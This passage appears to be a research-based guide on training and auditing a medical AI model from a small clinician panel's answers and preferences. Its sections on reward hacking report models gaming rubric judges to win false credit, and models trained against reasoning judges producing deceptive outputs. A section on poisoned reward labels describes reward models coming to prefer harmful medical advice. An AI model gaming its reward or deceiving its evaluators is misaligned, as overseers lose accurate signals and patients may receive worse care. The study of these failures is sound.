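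Training on preferences alone, with no written answers, worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. They read 50 responses by hand and found that the untrained model often gave an answer with no working, even when told to reason step by step. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it showed more working but still didn't follow the required format reliably or get many more answers right. Spending a tenth or less of the budget on written answers before DPO fixed the format and raised performance on mathematics by 15 to 20%.

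The likely reason is DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. If π₀ rarely produces step-by-step answers, the penalty limits how far DPO can shift the model toward them. Reducing β, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly, which fits this explanation. Training on a few written answers before DPO changes π₀ itself.

These comparisons assume that a written answer and a preference cost the same. To relax this assumption, Raghavendra and colleagues first calculated their own costs for data generated by GPT-4o, which were $0.0023 per written answer and $0.0011 per preference, or about 2:1. For human work, they cite earlier projects that paid $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per preference. They describe this as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but those prices give a ratio between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1. They also simulated ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Under most of these, buying some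 written answers first and spending the rest of the budget on preferences was worthwhile. Written answers kept their advantage when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than preferences.

The clinicians' assumed ratio of 3:1 falls inside that range, but their budget is far smaller. At their speeds, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written answers, would take 1,250 hours, more than twenty times what the panel has. Even 1,000 written answers would take 500 hours.

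The crossover may also fall in a different place for specialists. The data came from crowds and language models, and the models in training were small and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A written answer therefore gave them a lot of new information, including what a reply should look like. The medical assistant has already learned what a reply should look like. It may also write more complete replies than a busy doctor does, as GPT-5.4 did on HealthBench Professional. Training it to imitate the doctor could then supply the one fact it was missing but make its replies worse in every other respect. But specialist votes may be harder to learn from than crowd votes if they depend on a single dose or date in a long text. The sizes of both effects are unknown.

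### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

Shaikh and colleagues used fewer than ten written examples from one person. Their method, DITTO, begins with brief supervised fine-tuning on those examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO treats the person's text as preferred to each of them. It trains the model on these pairs with DPO, has the updated model write new answers, and repeats the cycle. Some pairs also rank the model's later answers above its earlier ones. DITTO thus gets a large set of preferences from a few examples without asking anyone to compare answers.

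DITTO was tested on the writing of 20 authors, with seven training texts from each. GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and supervised fine-tuning on the same texts won 65%. In another study, 16 people each supplied four example emails and judged the results themselves. DITTO won 69% of comparisons, supervised fine-tuning won 56%, and GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 52%.

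The researchers then compared demonstrations with preferences directly. One person wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of outputs. Training on all 500 choices worked less well than using DITTO with the four demonstrations. When the pairs came from the original model, the choices barely helped, because none of its outputs resembled what the person wanted. When the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the choices did help, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

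The ratio is striking, but it comes from a very small experiment with one person, which the researchers call preliminary. The goal was to sound like that person, which is about the most favourable goal for demonstrations. The two arms also differed in their training method, since the demonstrations benefited from DITTO's extra pairs and the choices were used in ordinary DPO. The reason the choices failed should still carry over to medicine. If the assistant never suggests an early INR test, 500 votes on its outputs will not teach it to suggest one.

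DITTO's central assumption, that a person's own answer is better than the model's, is less safe in medicine. An email I write is in my style by definition, but a clinician's answer may be worse than the assistant's. If the assistant's outputs were better on 30 of 100 prompts, DITTO would label nearly a third of its pairs the wrong way round.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their method can produce a model that scores higher than the demonstrations. The proof requires that better answers than the expert's exist and that training gets close enough to them. But the method's derivation assumes that the expert's answers already earn the highest possible average score, which would mean no model could score higher. The result therefore applies only when that assumption is false, and in that case the automatic pairs become unreliable.

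A narrower problem was forgetting. Some models trained on a few emails refused to write computer code, and a typical reply was that the model had no idea how. The researchers solved this by switching off the added training for unrelated requests.

### Later tests of the small-data result

Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on a different subject in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10 to 100 examples of appropriate behaviour in Arab countries and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Supervised fine-tuning and DITTO both beat DPO, and all three beat the original model. The original model could already follow instructions, so the advantage of written answers in small datasets doesn't come only from teaching the format to a model that lacks it.

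With the full data of more than 30,000 pairs, the results are mixed. The paper concludes that preference methods generally do better on the multiple-choice test, but the supervised models in that comparison had trained on a different dataset. For free-form answers, where both kinds of training used the same data, supervised fine-tuning had the best average score in four of six combinations of model and language. In one of the other two, it made the model worse, mostly because the model's Arabic became less fluent. A judge model gave the free-form scores, and some of the margins are tiny.

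A developer can also put the examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had a model attempt each task, explain how its attempt differed from the person's text, and keep the failed attempt and the explanation in the prompt for next time. This beat DITTO in 77% of comparisons on average, but it used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, while DITTO had trained a much smaller Mistral model. With only the examples in the prompt, the two larger models already beat DITTO in about 70% of comparisons, so most of the gain probably came from using stronger models. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) has a model infer a written description of someone's preferences from a few samples. Adding this description to the examples improved results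 by up to 9%, and the person can read and correct it.

For a team with a few expert answers and access to a strong model, prompting is the obvious first step because it takes an afternoon and can't damage the model.

### A reward model trained on scientists' judgments

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether a reward model can learn expert taste. Each scientist received five research hypotheses that AI models had generated from the scientist's own recent papers, and rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers converted these into pairs of hypotheses rated by the same person, which removes differences in strictness between raters. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the pairs, using the reward-model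 loss with an added term for how far apart the two ratings were.

The table shows how often each model picked the hypothesis the scientist rated higher, on pairs held back from training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings, tested in biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings, tested in social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
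| Best general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research as a judge model | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The general reward model was trained on millions of preferences, so a large number of ordinary votes does not replace votes from people in the field. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because it gives each hypothesis only one overall score. Scientists tended to rate ideas close to their own work as more probable but less novel, so a single score could not track both ratings.

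Bao and colleagues compare their results with the 61% rate at which two reviewers of a conference paper agree on which of two submissions is better. The model's 69% is higher, but that doesn't mean it is a better judge than a reviewer. If two experts agree 61% of the time because each is right about 73% of the time, a perfect judge would match a single expert's choice about 73% of the time. That would put 69% close to the ceiling, but the ceiling is a guess because reviewing papers differs from rating hypotheses.

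The study shows that the number of pairs can overstate how much information they contain. Five ranked hypotheses give ten pairs, but the researchers trained only on the four pairs of neighbours. With all ten, accuracy reached about 90% on the training data but stayed below 60% on new pairs. The extra pairs added no information because they followed from the others. Even the neighbouring pairs number up to about 18,000 for each quality, some fifty times the clinicians' 360.

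### How far bad labels spread

A reward model also passes on errors in its labels, and errors in one subject can spread to others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained each of two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful answer labeled as better. One pair concerns a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says that a doctor should see her that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry.

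The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs written by a different AI model, covering eight fields. Before training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any pair. After training on medicine, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety. After training on finance, it did so in 97%.

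The fault was weaker on pairs built around open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the two versions preferred the harmful answer only 17% and 37% of the time. It spread more to bad advice than to harmful answers in general, which makes it harder to notice. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the faulty versions lost only about five points overall and still outscored the other reward model in its original state. A developer who relied on that test would probably have approved them.

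Puri and Prakash used the same 1,000 pairs to train the language models from which the reward models had been built. Supervised fine-tuning used only the harmful answers, while DPO used both answers in each pair. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer across all eight fields. A language model favours the answer to which it gives the higher average probability per word. The ranges in the table cover training on medicine and on finance.

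| Starting model | Language model before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

The reward models were the most vulnerable, but the size of the gap means little because scores and word probabilities are such different measures. The language models' written answers are better evidence. When the researchers asked them open-ended questions, 1% to 8% of the answers from the fine-tuned versions were misaligned, compared with none of 800 answers from the DPO versions. Training on harmful reference answers led the models to write harmful text, while training on harmful preferences mostly changed how they ranked text written by others.

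The change inside the reward models happened in two stages. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, which is a direction in space, and scores the answer by the angle between that direction and a fixed one. Training first moved sound and harmful answers closer together, cutting the angle between them from 28 degrees to about 4 in the Llama-based model. A further shift of about a degree then reversed the order of their scores. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs, the first stage was well under way, but the models still preferred the sound answer in at least 92% of pairs.

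The squeezing also happened in a control model, which learned from 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. It then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. The researchers suggest this happened because the politer answers tended to leave out specific causes and options, and the harmful answers were also the more reassuring ones. This may be the most relevant result in the paper for the clinicians, because the six people on the panel will not consistently vote for dangerous advice but could easily share a liking for warm, unspecific replies.

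Every label in the main experiment was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a panel would do if it were wrong 5% or 10% of the time. Puri and Prakash also did not train a language model against any of their faulty reward models, so it is plausible but untested that the faults would carry over to a language model.

### Training the assistant with 60 hours

The panel's 120 answers and 360 comparisons are both far below the point where training on preferences began to outperform training on written answers. In that range, the evidence from Raghavendra, Shaikh, Liang and their colleagues all favours written answers, though none of it comes from specialists. The 360 comparisons are also too few to train a reward model from scratch.

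Whether to collect a preference or a reference answer for a given prompt depends on how often the assistant already answers it acceptably. The team can have the assistant answer each prompt ten times and look for an acceptable answer. If it gets the warfarin question right 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten answers calls for an early test, and a clinician can then teach the assistant by choosing that answer over a bad one. If it is right 1% of the time, the chance falls to 10%, and someone will probably have to write the answer.

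When a clinician corrects one of the assistant's outputs, the team gets a reference answer and also a preference pair, made up of the corrected text and the original. The corrected text keeps the assistant's usual length and layout, so there is little for training to change except the fault. To limit anchoring, the clinician should list the essential points before reading the draft. A second clinician should then compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and the team should discard the correction if the second clinician prefers the original.

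The team must divide the 100 prompts so that it doesn't test the assistant on prompts used for training. Suppose it uses 60 for training. At 30 minutes for each correction and 10 for each check, those 60 prompts take 40 hours. The remaining 20 hours cover three clinicians comparing the trained and untrained assistants on each of the other 40 prompts. With so few prompts and clinicians, the comparison would reliably detect only a large improvement, with a win rate somewhere above 70%.

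Sixty corrected answers are enough to try supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on the same pairs, and to compare both with putting the most relevant corrections in the prompt. Before using the clinicians' 20 hours, the team should test every candidate on questions whose safe answers it already knows and that fall outside the training subjects, including some on money, law and home safety. This test takes no expert time, and it would have exposed the faulty reward models.

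## Using reference answers to guide automatic judges and rewards

Sixty corrected answers give a model little text to imitate, but each one can also serve as an answer key. A judge model with the clinician's reply about warfarin in its prompt can compare ten thousand outputs to it without taking any more of the clinician's time. The assistant can then learn from the judge's assessments of its own outputs instead of copying the clinician's wording.

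### From a reference answer to a reward

The assistant starts by writing several outputs for one prompt. The judge scores each of them against the reference, or looks at two at a time and picks the one that agrees with it better. The developer can then train on the best and worst outputs as a preference pair, using DPO. Another option is to treat the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each reward into an advantage:

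advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so if every output about warfarin leaves out the INR test and earns the same low score, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing, however good the reference is.

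The judge can compare outputs with the reference directly or check them against a rubric made from it. A program can also score outputs without a judge by counting the words they share with the reference.

### A medical question with its rubric

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer gives the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm.

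A model turned this answer into seven criteria. The table shortens them and shows the researchers' weights for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) items and for pitfalls avoided (0.9). The two outputs are invented. One says only to give about 150 mEq, since a faster correction is risky. The other works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Short safe answer | Full dose with working |
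|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Calls the acidosis severe and in need of caution | 0.3 | no | half |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | yes | no |

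The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by 5.3, the total weight of all seven. The short answer scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. The full-dose answer scores 0.32 with a strict judge, but 0.51 with a lenient one that credits the two half-met criteria.

Suppose the group also contains a complete answer, which earns 1, and a useless one, which earns 0. With the strict judge, the short safe answer has an advantage of +0.10 and the full-dose answer has −0.37. With the lenient judge, the advantages are −0.03 and +0.03, so training would make the assistant slightly more likely to recommend five times the right dose and slightly less likely to give the short safe answer.

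*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a rubric adds up criterion scores, an output can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria that must all be met. For example, a rubric could give no credit to an answer with an unsafe dose, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Counting shared words

The cheapest comparison needs no judge. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of an output's words and short phrases also appear in the reference:

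BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the output's single words that the reference also contains, p₂ is the share of its two-word phrases, and so on. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

If the reference contains "She needs an INR test within three days", an output that says "three weeks" instead of "three days" scores 0.84 for that sentence. "Arrange an INR check in the next 72 hours" scores zero because it shares no phrase of three or more words with the reference.

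BLEU does better on longer answers to everyday questions than this example suggests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used it to predict which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. With five model-written references per question, it was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 77% and 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the reference, and with a single reference from a very small model it fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

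They then used BLEU as the reward for training on 5,000 prompts. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average across four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with a reward model instead raised it to 45.9, and fine-tuning on the references raised it to 40.0. On a Llama model, fine-tuning did slightly better than BLEU. People wrote about 45% of the references in the pool the prompts came from, and models wrote the rest. Most of the prompts concerned writing, where matching the reference's layout and main facts accounts for much of an answer's quality. In medicine, one wrong word can matter more than those similarities, so the clinicians' references need a judge that can detect errors such as "weeks" in place of "days".

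### What a judge gains from an expert's answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge model depends on a reference. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, after correcting 15 of its model-written references. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses, and three people marked each response correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict.

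Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct response of two, on questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
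| The same, on questions it could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade one response, on questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| The same, on questions it could not answer | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o judged responses poorly on questions it had answered wrong itself, and using its own wrong answer as the reference made it worse at picking between two responses. A human-written reference closed most of the gap. It also helped small models so much that Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference often judged better than GPT-4o without one.

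The human graders used the same reference, which may explain part of the agreement. This matters less here than it would in medicine because the finance questions have definite answers.

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with people averaged 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. When the researchers made the references subtly wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the 0.50 with a reference answer to an unrelated question. The judges marked good responses wrong for contradicting an incorrect reference, although they occasionally identified the mistake and overruled it.

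When GPT-4o's own answers were used as references, after people had confirmed that they were correct, agreement was 0.61. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking a model's answers can be enough. This could save the clinicians time when they prepare references for training. The judge model would answer all 100 prompts, and a clinician would list the essential points for each prompt before checking the model's answer. At 15 minutes a prompt, the clinician's work would take 25 hours. If 20 answers turned out to be wrong, writing replacements would take another 10 hours, making 35 hours instead of the 50 needed to write all 100 references. The saving is uncertain, because a missing blood test is harder to spot than a wrong figure in a lease calculation.

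GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right. Current models can answer many more, so they probably need an expert's answer less often, but a team can't tell which questions still need one without an expert. Models also start out less reliable in fields with fewer definite answers. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared GPT-4 with specialists in dietetics and mental health on 25 questions and found only moderate agreement.

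Close comparisons are difficult even with a sound reference. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 pairs of long answers of similar quality, with references that experts had checked. People with doctorates agreed with the original annotators' verdicts about 80% of the time, and the best automatic judge did so 61% of the time. The judges were especially bad at recognising ties. GPT-4o, the best of those tested on ties, called a tie in at most 15% of the cases where people had. Newer models may well do better than the older ones tested, but the result suggests using a judge to catch outputs that contradict the reference and leaving fine distinctions between good outputs to people.

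### References from a stronger model

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of reference-guided judges. Eleven open models judged pairs of outputs from five datasets that already included human preferences. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. Using the researchers' own prompt without a reference, the judges matched the human choice 73.7% of the time. Adding a reference raised this to 79.1% and raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

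The instructions mattered as much as the reference. Two earlier prompts that supplied the same references but gave less guidance on how to use them reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The more successful prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and treat it as an example of a good answer.

Weak judges gained the most from reference answers. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one mid-sized Qwen model got slightly worse. A reference seems to supply knowledge that the judge lacks, which fits the finance results.

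Shi and colleagues also used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 answered 60,000 prompts, and two smaller models first learned to imitate those answers. Each model then wrote five new outputs per prompt and judged every pair of its own outputs, using DeepSeek's answer as a reference. The best and worst outputs became a preference pair for DPO. The table gives scores on two public tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares outputs with GPT-4's.

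| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then word overlap (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then its own judgments, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then its own judgments, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then an existing reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

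Models that judged themselves using references gained between 2.3 and 5.6 points more than models that judged themselves without them. Their results matched or beat those from a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data.

None of this shows what experts' answers would add. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all 60,000 training references for about $40, whereas clinicians spending half an hour on each would need 30,000 hours. The experiment is evidence that a weaker model can learn from a stronger one's answers in this way, but a hospital with access to the stronger model might use that model instead.

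The paper has much less evidence on human references. One of its authors, a language-technology researcher, revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for a set of 319 deliberately misleading pairs, without seeing the outputs, which was a good precaution. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points for the four judges tested, or about five or six more correct verdicts each. However, the researchers had picked those 23 from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so new references could hardly have lowered its score. The references were also edited machine drafts for general instructions, so the result is little evidence of what a specialist's answer would contribute on a specialist's question.

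### Reference answers turned into 39,000 preference pairs

A judge that grades against reference answers needs one for every prompt. A developer might hope to avoid this by training a reward model, which needs no reference, on the judge's verdicts and then using it on prompts that no expert has answered. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this for Chinese law in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*. They took legal questions with authoritative answers, mostly from judicial exams, and sampled six responses to each. GPT-5.2 scored the responses against the reference, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a question became a preference pair, yielding about 39,000 pairs.

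They trained two kinds of model on these pairs, one that gives each response a numerical score and one that writes a verdict on two responses. They tested the models on a separate set of 1,331 pairs that legal annotators had verified.

| Judge | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reference | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Untrained, with the reference in its prompt | 82.3% | 71.1% |
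| Trained to give scores | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write verdicts | 79.0% | 70.8% |

On the newer model, Qwen3, showing the judge the reference worked better than either kind of training, and training it to give scores made it worse than no training. Huang and colleagues conclude that training brings limited and inconsistent gains. That is fair for Qwen3, but the older model gained five to seven points from training, and training it to give scores worked slightly better than showing it the reference. The pairs probably taught the older model some law that Qwen3 already knew.

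The test also favours judges that see the reference answers. Annotators had built its rubrics partly from those answers, and the rubrics determined which response in each pair counted as better, so a judge with the reference could see much of the basis for the labels. Even so, the results are a reason not to spend the clinicians' time on training a reward model from their references. The team already has a reference for every training prompt and can show it to the judge.

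### The same answers as text to imitate and as a key

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and their comparison bears directly on how to use expert answers. They trained the model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
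| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Comparing outputs with reference answers worked much better than imitating expert answers, and converting the references into rubrics worked better still. Rubrics written by a model that could see the reference were about as useful as rubrics written by people. Rubrics the model wrote without the reference were no better than direct comparison with the reference, although the paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better.

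The ranking may not carry over to other tests. HealthBench awards points for meeting criteria, which favors a model trained on criteria and counts against doctors' brief replies. The same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, also gave the training rewards and the test scores, so any feature it scored too highly would have raised both.

In another comparison, the model scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics used in training included warnings about pitfalls. The researchers suggest that the warnings didn't help because a model writing a rubric struggles to foresee the most dangerous mistakes. If so, a clinician with little time to improve a rubric should spend it adding the dangerous mistakes that the model missed.

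### Learning to please the judge

A model in training gets its reward from the judge, so it can gain as much from the judge's mistakes as from better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this happens by training the same small Qwen model on medical and science rubrics with two different judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. The panel took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

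With the weaker judge, the share of false credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65%. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the model improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, false credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model was still improving at the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an output met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. For example, a warfarin output that mentions "INR monitoring" could earn the points for an early test. Writing criteria that each state one checkable thing, including the time limit, should make these mistakes less likely.

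A better judge doesn't fix the problems with a bad rubric, however. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges using the rubrics preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics had only positive weights, so adding material could earn points, and false statements weren't penalized unless a criterion covered them. The judges without rubrics were also models, not doctors, but they preferred the more concise answers even though automatic judges usually lean towards longer ones.

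The problem extends beyond rubrics. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against judges without reference answers also learned to produce outputs the judges scored highly, and that models trained against judges that reason before scoring earned their high marks through deceptive outputs.

Researchers have proposed several defences. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the model does not keep optimising the same rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which combining rewards from rubrics and exact checks worked better than using either alone. In the bicarbonate example, a simple program could check the dose, and the judge would assess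 only the explanation.

It also helps to detect gaming early. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* grades the same outputs with the training judge and a stronger judge from another company, and tracks the gap between their scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that researchers can test whether their detection methods work when a model starts to exploit those biases.

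Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collect its answers, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. While the model is learning real content, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score peaked.

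### Good answers that differ from the reference

A judge can also penalize a correct output for differing from the reference. Shi and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This stops models from padding their answers, but the assistant could also lose points for asking whether another antibiotic could be used instead, if the clinician's reply about warfarin didn't mention one.

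In Huang and colleagues' tests, references helped all five judges overall. On legal drafting tasks such as indictments and defence pleadings, they raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 but lowered GPT-4o's by three points and Kimi K2.5's by five. These tasks had only 124 pairs, so each change comes from a few verdicts. Still, it is plausible that weaker judges treat a reference as the only acceptable draft.

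A judge can compare each output with several references instead of one. Shi and colleagues found that using five references and taking a vote among the resulting verdicts raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%. But strong general models wrote all five references, which probably resembled one another more than two doctors' treatment plans would. When references recommend different care, the judge should score the output against each one and keep the best score, as human graders would, instead of taking a vote.

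Some sound answers will still differ from every reference. The clinicians can cover many of them with little effort by filling in the "acceptable alternative" row of each record and including that row in the judge's prompt. The judge can also have a third verdict, "differs from the reference but may be sound", which sends the output to a clinician instead of giving it a low reward. If clinicians accept the same alternative several times, they can add it to the record.

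Clinicians who have not seen the references or rubrics should compare the trained assistant with the original, whatever the judge's prompt contains. Ten hours is enough time for 60 comparisons, ten from each of the six clinicians, all on different prompts outside the training set. With the modest differences between clinicians assumed earlier, these carry about as much information as 41 independent votes. That is too few to confirm a small improvement, but it would very probably reveal a strong preference for the original, since about 29 independent votes are enough to detect a 75% preference. The team should also save copies of the assistant during training. If the clinicians prefer the original, the team can then test an earlier copy before discarding the whole run.

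## Auditing a model in a sensitive domain

If the clinicians prefer the trained assistant to the original, the team has a good reason to keep it, but not yet a reason to let patients use it, because the better of two outputs can still put someone in hospital. A developer training a model needs to know which of two outputs is better, while an auditor needs to know whether the outputs are safe enough for a particular use.

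Suppose clinicians prefer the new version on 60 of the 100 prompts, and both versions give dangerous advice on the same 20.

| | Prompts | New version preferred | Old version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither output is dangerous | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| Both outputs are dangerous | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The new version wins 60% of the time in both rows, so the votes don't show that one prompt in five leads to dangerous advice.

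A model can improve at medicine in general while becoming less safe on one subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench Professional and the percentage of the model's replies that broke OpenAI's safety policies in long conversations with simulated users who try to make it fail.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional score | 48.1 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
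| Unsafe replies, mental health | 1.5% | 18.0% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe replies, emotional reliance on AI | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Unsafe replies, self-harm | 2.3% | 13.2% | 14.4% |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench Professional score rose by 12 points, but unsafe replies about self-harm became about six times as common. An auditor of GPT-5.4 would therefore have been wrong to assume that its successors would be at least as safe.

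### How much a clean result proves

If the new version gives no dangerous answers to 100 prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. A model that fails on a share p of prompts has a (1 − p)^100 chance of passing 100 independent prompts. That chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so the team can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts, so the team would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

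An assistant that answers 1,000 such messages a week with a 3% failure rate gives 30 dangerous answers, but it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

The calculation assumes that the clinicians notice every dangerous answer. If they notice only 80%, finding none is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If they were ten variations on each of ten cases, and the assistant handled all variations of a case alike, the limit would rise to 26%.

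Testing single replies can also understate the risk in a long conversation. If 1% of replies are dangerous and the failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one dangerous reply.

When there are failures, the count needs a margin of error too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 may be no better. If 20 of 100 answers are dangerous, the interval is about 13% to 29%.

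The acceptable failure rate is a judgment call that depends on how bad the failures are and what patients would do without the assistant. The team should set a limit for each level of severity, and choose the method for calculating an interval, before anyone sees the results.

### What changes when the prompts are hard

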